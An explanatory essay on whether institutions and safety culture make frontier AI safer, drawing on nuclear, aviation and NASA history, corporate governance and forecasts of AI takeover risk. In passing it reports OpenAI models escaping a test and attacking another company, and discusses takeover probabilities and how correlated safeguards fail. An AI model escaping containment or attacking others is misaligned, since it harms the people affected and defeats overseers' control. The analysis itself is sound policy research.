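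People who resign from AI companies can describe what happened inside them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also left OpenAI and criticised it, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Their accounts agree in important ways, but people who are content rarely resign in public. The silence of other former staff is no more reliable as evidence, because until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. California's law on frontier models now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

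A company's sacrifices after an incident are better evidence of its safety culture than its announcements. Sam Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share offering after the July break-in is some evidence, as is Anthropic's decision to open itself to outside evaluators. A pause in training would be stronger evidence, because the company would lose time to its competitors. But NASA stopped shuttle flights for dangers it recognised as clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, and kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Halting work after a break-in, which is a clear danger, would not show that an AI company would also stop for an ambiguous one.

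### Who can say no

Somebody also needs the power to stop a release and a reason to use it. Anthropic's plan for selling shares, filed in October 2026, divides that power in an unusual way between a trust and the company's seven founders. The trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The founders hold, through a company that belongs to them, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

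Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to release a model sooner. But the arrangement protects safety only if the founders and trustees want it to, and the trust's powers can change. Directors also depend on what staff tell them. NASA's top officials had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but did not hear that engineers had objected.

A board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may still be unable to make the removal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. The episode doesn't prove that staff opposed caution, because the board had not accused him of a particular safety failure.

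### Measuring culture before an accident

Nobody has a validated measure linking safety culture to outcomes in AI companies, which is the main weakness in the case that culture decides whether safeguards work. Without such a measure, critics can judge a company's culture by whether it has had a recent incident.

Older industries have tried to measure culture for decades, with mixed results. Silbey found many competing surveys that gave managers little reliable guidance. Most recorded individual workers' attitudes, which are only part of how an organisation behaves. BP's injury rates had improved before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, but injuries from slips and falls are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. Reviewers were broadly satisfied with TEPCO's safety culture a year before its Fukushima plant flooded.

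Surveys taken after an accident also have problems. After the Columbia accident, NASA hired a consultancy to survey its staff and transform its culture within 36 months. Only 40% of staff replied. Vaughan objected that insiders may not notice their own assumptions, and thought outsiders should watch meetings and read documents. She also noted that the consultancy's remedies focused on training managers to listen and engineers to speak up, and did not address budgets or schedules.

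Some surveys do track safety. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled studies of "safety climate", meaning workers' shared view of how much their employer values safety, and found that workplaces with better scores had fewer injuries. But past injuries predicted the scores better than the scores predicted later injuries, so some of the link exists because workers rate a workplace lower after someone gets hurt.

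Researchers have also studied organisations that seem unusually reliable, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit habits such as paying close attention to small failures, keeping backup systems and letting the people nearest a problem make decisions with this reliability. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear weapons, which have never exploded by accident. He found repeated near misses in once-secret records, as well as backup systems that had themselves created danger, so the organisation was less safe than its clean record suggested.

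The small number of AI companies creates an extra statistical problem. Suppose three companies with a good culture each have a serious incident every four years, and three with a poor culture each have one every two years. Researchers would need about 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which would take roughly 30 years. The companies and their models would have changed greatly long before then.

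Near misses are more common, but counting them can reward the wrong companies. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital nursing teams in the 1990s, the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting them. An AI company that encourages staff to report problems could likewise look more dangerous than one whose staff are afraid to. Outside evaluators could avoid this problem by planting known faults in a company's systems and recording how many the staff report, how quickly managers respond and whether the release date changes.

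## How well does the argument hold for AI?

Much of the case that politics and culture shape AI safety comes from nuclear reactors and airliners, which have a long enough history to test the claim. That history is a good guide to AI only where AI shares the features that made those technologies safe or dangerous. Even where it does, good institutions might be useless without a reliable way to control powerful AI systems, and countries might not have the settled attitudes to risk that cultural explanations assume.

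### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorted them into four groups. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make a recommendation.

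| Problem | Nuclear history studied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | Secrecy around the first atomic bomb; the failed Baruch Plan for international control | Mostly a warning, though governments briefly took radical ideas seriously |
| Strategy between rival powers | Deterrence, arms races, limits on the spread of weapons | Useful concepts, but AI competition as a whole is not an arms race |
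| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Copying the IAEA would not work; controlling chips may be more practical than inspecting software |
| Domestic safety rules | Nuclear regulators, liability law, incident reports | Optimistic: governments can adapt proven methods |

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent, and rivals will probably reject any AI agreement that does the same. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once somebody releases a trained model, anyone can copy it.

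The works on domestic safety bear most directly on whether institutions make products safer. They recommend setting limits on risk in advance, giving one regulator enough technical expertise to audit developers, and investigating near misses. Their optimism depends on such methods having made nuclear power safer. The methods probably did, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better equipment.

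Hatz answers critics who think AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. She argues that the comparison can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable even if the two are not closely alike. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas but a weak defence of it as evidence, because she counts a nuclear policy as a useful lesson whether or not it would suit AI. Her selection rules also favour the analogy, because they exclude writers who examined it and found nothing to recommend.

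### Why engineers can know how safe an airliner is

Each critical system on an airliner must fail less than once in a billion flight hours. A single test unit would have to run for 114,000 years to show this, so regulators combine tests with calculation. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent.

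*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that engineers cannot establish such tiny probabilities this way. Birds fly in flocks, so one engine's chance of hitting a bird is not independent of the other's. Tests also have to resemble real use in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure they have identified all of those ways. Yet airliners are about as reliable as regulators predict.

His explanation is that the predictions really come from the records of earlier aircraft. Three conditions make those records useful:

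- Manufacturers change designs slowly, so experience with old models applies to new ones. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use.
- Airlines fly so much that rare faults come to light.
- Investigators trace failures to their causes, and engineers correct the design. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke up because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows since.

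Concorde met neither of the first two conditions. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear, and it made only about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. Downer considers it about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, but one crash is weak evidence. An airliner that crashed on average once in a million flights would have a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000. Downer also thinks regulators would probably have refused such an unfamiliar design if the British and French governments had not invested so much in it politically.

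In operating experience, nuclear reactors are closer to Concorde than to a Boeing 737. About 400 were running in 2011, in several basic types and many local variations. Downer writes that even if every one had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. A short record can still refute a claim of extreme safety. Estimates he cites put the historical rate at one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far higher than official assessments predicted. But safety depends on more than reliability, because a containment building can stop a meltdown from hurting anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island.

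### Airliner or reactor?

AI's everyday errors are like an airliner's, because people use chatbots so much that developers can measure common failures quickly and correct them. Its possible catastrophes are more like a reactor's, because very rare failures can take too long to measure. By the rule of three, 55 days of use without a failure would be enough to show that the hypothetical medical chatbot's failure rate is below one in 10 million, but showing that it is below one in a billion would take 15 years. A developer that replaces its model every six months could never show the lower rate this way unless experience with the old model applied to the new one.

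The argument often does not hold well for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI's abilities change so fast that testing before release is "a moving target", and that people disagree more about what to measure than they do in aviation or drug trials. A new airliner has no abilities that its predecessor lacked entirely, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could do things earlier models could not, and it found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

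Backup safeguards in AI, like those in engines, can fail together. Suppose a developer installs two filters, each of which misses one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. If half the requests that get past the first also get past the second, perhaps because the developer trained both on similar examples, one in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many.

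AI developers have an advantage over aircraft and reactor builders, since they can copy a model and run millions of tests cheaply before release. But Downer's point about tests still applies, and more strongly where misuse is the danger. People who want to misuse a model, unlike the birds that hit aircraft engines, can study test results to find out what the developers missed.

An AI company could follow the airline model more closely by making smaller changes and waiting longer between them. It would give up some profit, as aircraft manufacturers did when they waited decades to make their planes lighter. Downer's account therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute about engineering and institutions. Engineers made airliners reliable, but they were able to because their industry was willing to postpone profitable improvements.

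### What stood behind voluntary safety

If governments cannot slow the industry down, companies might restrain one another. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies bodies through which companies in aviation and nuclear power did this. It draws four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. It concludes that such bodies can make frontier AI safer by drawing on the companies' expertise. It offers two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

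Successful voluntary bodies have usually had somebody powerful behind them. Two airliners crashed in the United States in 1996, killing 340 people, and a White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose the most useful improvements. By the team's own count, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% over the following decade. New equipment also contributed. Nobody had to join the team, but the FAA could write a rule if persuasion failed.

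INPO, the nuclear power industry's inspection body, relied on the support of the utilities' mutual insurer and the federal regulator, and on the utilities' shared reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies share a reputation in much the same way.

The other two pressures are weaker in AI. Frontier developers have no mutual insurer that charges a careless member more. The European Commission can fine them, but the US government relies on a voluntary accord and on powers it improvised when it forced Fable 5 off the market. American utilities in 1979 were also mostly regional monopolies, so they could charge customers for improvements and share their mistakes without losing business, whereas AI companies compete for the same users. RAND, a policy research institute, compared seven American compliance regimes and doubted that voluntary security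 commitments would hold up under such competition. It also warned that very strict rules could shut out small firms.

A shared reputation might be enough to make companies exchange information about attacks, which helps all of them. It is less likely to make a company delay a profitable model because its rivals think the safeguards are poor. To do that, an AI version of INPO would need the backing of a regulator that could stop the model's release, just as INPO had the backing of one that could close a nuclear plant.

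### Has talk of an arms race lowered the bar?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that competition has already damaged safety standards. The two work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and they are mainly concerned with military AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers can show that a system is safe enough only after society has decided how much risk it will accept.
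2. The United States made such decisions about nuclear power during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.
3. Governments have not agreed on limits for AI, so developers choose their own and cite a race with China to justify moving fast.
4. Developers also use established safety terms in looser senses, which makes their products seem to meet standards that they do not meet.
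5. Armed forces therefore adopt systems that would fail a traditional assessment.

The fourth step, which concerns safety cases, is the most specific. In older industries, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The limit on risk is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind reversed this order by using safety cases to set targets. They also object to general tests of a model's abilities, pointing out that aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions rather than "vehicles" in general.

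Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a safeguard may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. The filter in the earlier clinic example, which prevented nine in ten harmful cases, would only just reach the lowest level. AI developers rarely publish the failure rates needed to make this comparison for dangerous uses.

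The evidence that thresholds have fallen is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that AI has no agreed limits, so none could have been weakened. Military equipment does have established standards, but in their examples officials chose different kinds of test rather than relaxing a written limit. More recent events support their argument better. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors when they loosened safety commitments, and President Trump cut the government's early access to new models from a proposed 90 days to 30 after worrying about China.

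The paper's history is also too flattering to the nuclear industry. It describes broad democratic deliberation, but Starr inferred what risks people would accept from the risks they already took, and five appointed commissioners chose the 0.1% threshold in America's nuclear safety goals.

The best reply is that many of the AI researchers they criticise want the same thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the conventional definition of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". Several works in Hatz's review propose requiring developers to show that their risks stay below preset limits. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws on the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries for ways to manage AI risk. People who warn of an AI catastrophe also often want to slow the race, as Anthropic's chief executive did in September 2026,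 so their fears are not simply an excuse for moving fast.

Traditional methods also miss some dangers. Someone assessing a bank's chatbot would not check whether it could help a stranger make a nerve agent, so somebody has to test the underlying model for abilities that matter in any setting. Khlaaf and Myers West called such dangers speculative in 2025. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and attacked another company, in July 2026. Their demand for a numerical limit on risk is still reasonable, because finding a dangerous ability does not settle how much danger officials should allow.

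### Can institutions work without a technique?

Stephen Casper, a technical AI safety researcher, thinks his field pays too much attention to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. He argues that safety is a task for institutions and will never be finished.

He argues that alignment would be enough only if the people in control of AI were reliably responsible and no disaster arose from the combined effects of many systems. He doubts both. Powerful technologies have tended to spread, so some developers will eventually be reckless or malicious, and an aligned system would serve them too. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which reliably explode only when their owners want them to but still endanger the world because of politics. Better alignment could increase some risks by speeding up AI development and making systems more useful to criminals.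 He wants more effort to go into government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters.

His critics reply that a rule requiring companies to use the best safeguards will not help if the best safeguards do not work. They compare AI with research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories have handled such viruses without adequate protection, but better containment is still worth inventing. One group has to develop the equipment while another persuades laboratories to use it. Some critics also doubt that the task is endless. They argue that if AI becomes much more capable than people, it will transform institutions within decades, and that the most important thing is for those first very powerful systems to be aligned.

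Much of this disagreement depends on the technical question of whether current alignment methods are good enough. Casper thinks they more likely than not already are, and that a catastrophe would probably start with people who ignored the best practices of their time. More technical work would then add little, but if he is wrong, a careful company could follow every known precaution and still lose control of its system.

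Some failures in older industries came from bad management and others from gaps in technical knowledge. Managers at the company that ran Fukushima ignored a warning from their own engineers, which fits Casper's account. The Comet's designers tested its cabin but missed the danger because nobody yet understood it well enough. OpenAI's July incident is hard to classify because it appears to involve both misaligned models and a management failure to restrict them adequately.

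### Putting numbers on political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, published his own estimates of how likely AI systems would be to take control from humans under several levels of political will. He put the risk at about 45% under "Plan D", which roughly describes the present, with perhaps ten people inside each leading company trying to put safety measures in place without much support. He put it at about 7% under "Plan A", in which governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development down.

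Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. In July 2026, he and his co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario they call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that researchers spend a decade on alignment under a verified agreement. Greenblatt's newer estimate of the risk under Plan A is about 19%, which is 58% lower than the 45% figure. Reducing the risk to 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

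Greenblatt's estimates are worth considering because he came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But such contests score predictions that come true or fail within months. There has never been an AI takeover, or an international agreement to prevent one, so nobody can check whether such events happen about 45% of the time when Greenblatt gives them a 45% chance.

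Other informed people give very different figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", chosen for accuracy on earlier questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months and barely changed each other's minds. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, and AI has advanced a great deal since the tournament.

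Even the outcome would not settle whose estimate was right. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 45%. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 4.5%. If no takeover happens, the sceptic will have given that result a 95.5% chance and Greenblatt will have given it 55%. An observer who started out trusting them equally should then give the sceptic only about a 63% chance of being right.

Greenblatt's figures also do not isolate the effect of politics. Governments might sign a strong agreement only after a frightening accident, or only if AI progressed slowly, and either would change the risk even without an agreement. He expects much of an agreement's benefit to come from giving engineers time to solve technical problems. If those problems could not be solved, the extra time would mostly postpone the danger.

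An agreement might also make things worse. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the objection that if an agreement collapsed, the renewed race could be faster and more dangerous than the original. If an agreement would cut the risk from 45% to 19% if it held but raise it to 70% if it collapsed, it would be worth signing only if the chance of collapse were below about 51%. The 70% is invented, but any estimate of what political will can achieve should include the risk if an agreement collapses.

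### Why "which matters more?" may have no answer

Suppose a kind of AI system would cause 50 serious accidents over ten years if both the technique for controlling it and the institutions around it were weak. The table shows how many it would cause if either or both were strong.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technique | 50 | 40 |
| Strong technique | 45 | 5 |

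A strong technique and strong institutions together prevent 45 accidents, but each achieves little alone. Careless owners switch the technique off, and without it officials can restrict the system but cannot repair it.

Engineering's share of that credit depends on whether technique or institutions improve first. If engineers improve the technique first, accidents fall from 50 to 45, and better institutions then prevent another 40, so engineering seems to deserve 11% of the credit. If institutions improve first, accidents fall from 50 to 40, and better technique then prevents another 35, so engineering seems to deserve 78%. Both sequences start with 50 accidents and end with 5. Averaging the two shares would not tell a government what to do next. A government that started with weak technique and weak institutions and improved only one of them would prevent at most 10 of the 50 accidents.

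Some safeguards do allow a clear answer. If the strong technique cut accidents to six even when used carelessly, most of the credit would go to engineering in either order. A reactor's containment building comes close, because it holds in radioactive material even when operators make mistakes. Aviation's collision-avoidance system was less self-sufficient, because pilots also needed a rule telling them to obey it over a controller.

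Like the technique in the table, most current AI safeguards work only if the owner cooperates. A company can turn off a filter, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Better alignment would not change this if it only made models more faithful to whoever controls them. Engineers might one day build protection that a careless or hostile owner cannot remove, which would weaken the case for the importance of institutions.

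### Is Europe more cautious than America?

Cultural explanations of AI policy often start from the idea that Europeans fear new technology and Americans embrace it. The European Union's AI Act, which has no American equivalent, seems to confirm this, as do European governments' tighter restrictions on genetically modified crops and hormone-treated beef.

Other examples point the opposite way. American regulators were stricter about fine particles in the air and quicker to turn away blood donors who might have been exposed to mad cow disease in Britain. A writer can support either stereotype by choosing which cases to cite.

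James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2005 study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and scored whether European or American rules on each were stricter in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average across the 100 risks, they found no significant difference between European and American strictness over the whole period. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European caution from about 1990. But trends varied widely from one risk to another, and the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter.

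The study's sample of 100 could easily have missed a small difference. Its average gives an obscure chemical the same weight as a major cause of death, so Europe could still have been more cautious about the risks people cared about most. The study scored written rules but not how strictly officials enforced them. Its data end in 2004, long before either side regulated chatbots.

Even so, the result seriously weakens the claim that a general European fear of risk explains the AI Act. Such a fear should appear across many risks, but it hardly appeared in a random sample of them. A narrower cultural explanation could still be right, for example that Europeans are especially protective of privacy because of their experience of dictatorship. That would help explain why the Act protects fundamental rights, but not why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in the summer of 2026, a few weeks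 after the United States, supposedly the less cautious of the two, had forced a leading model off the market.
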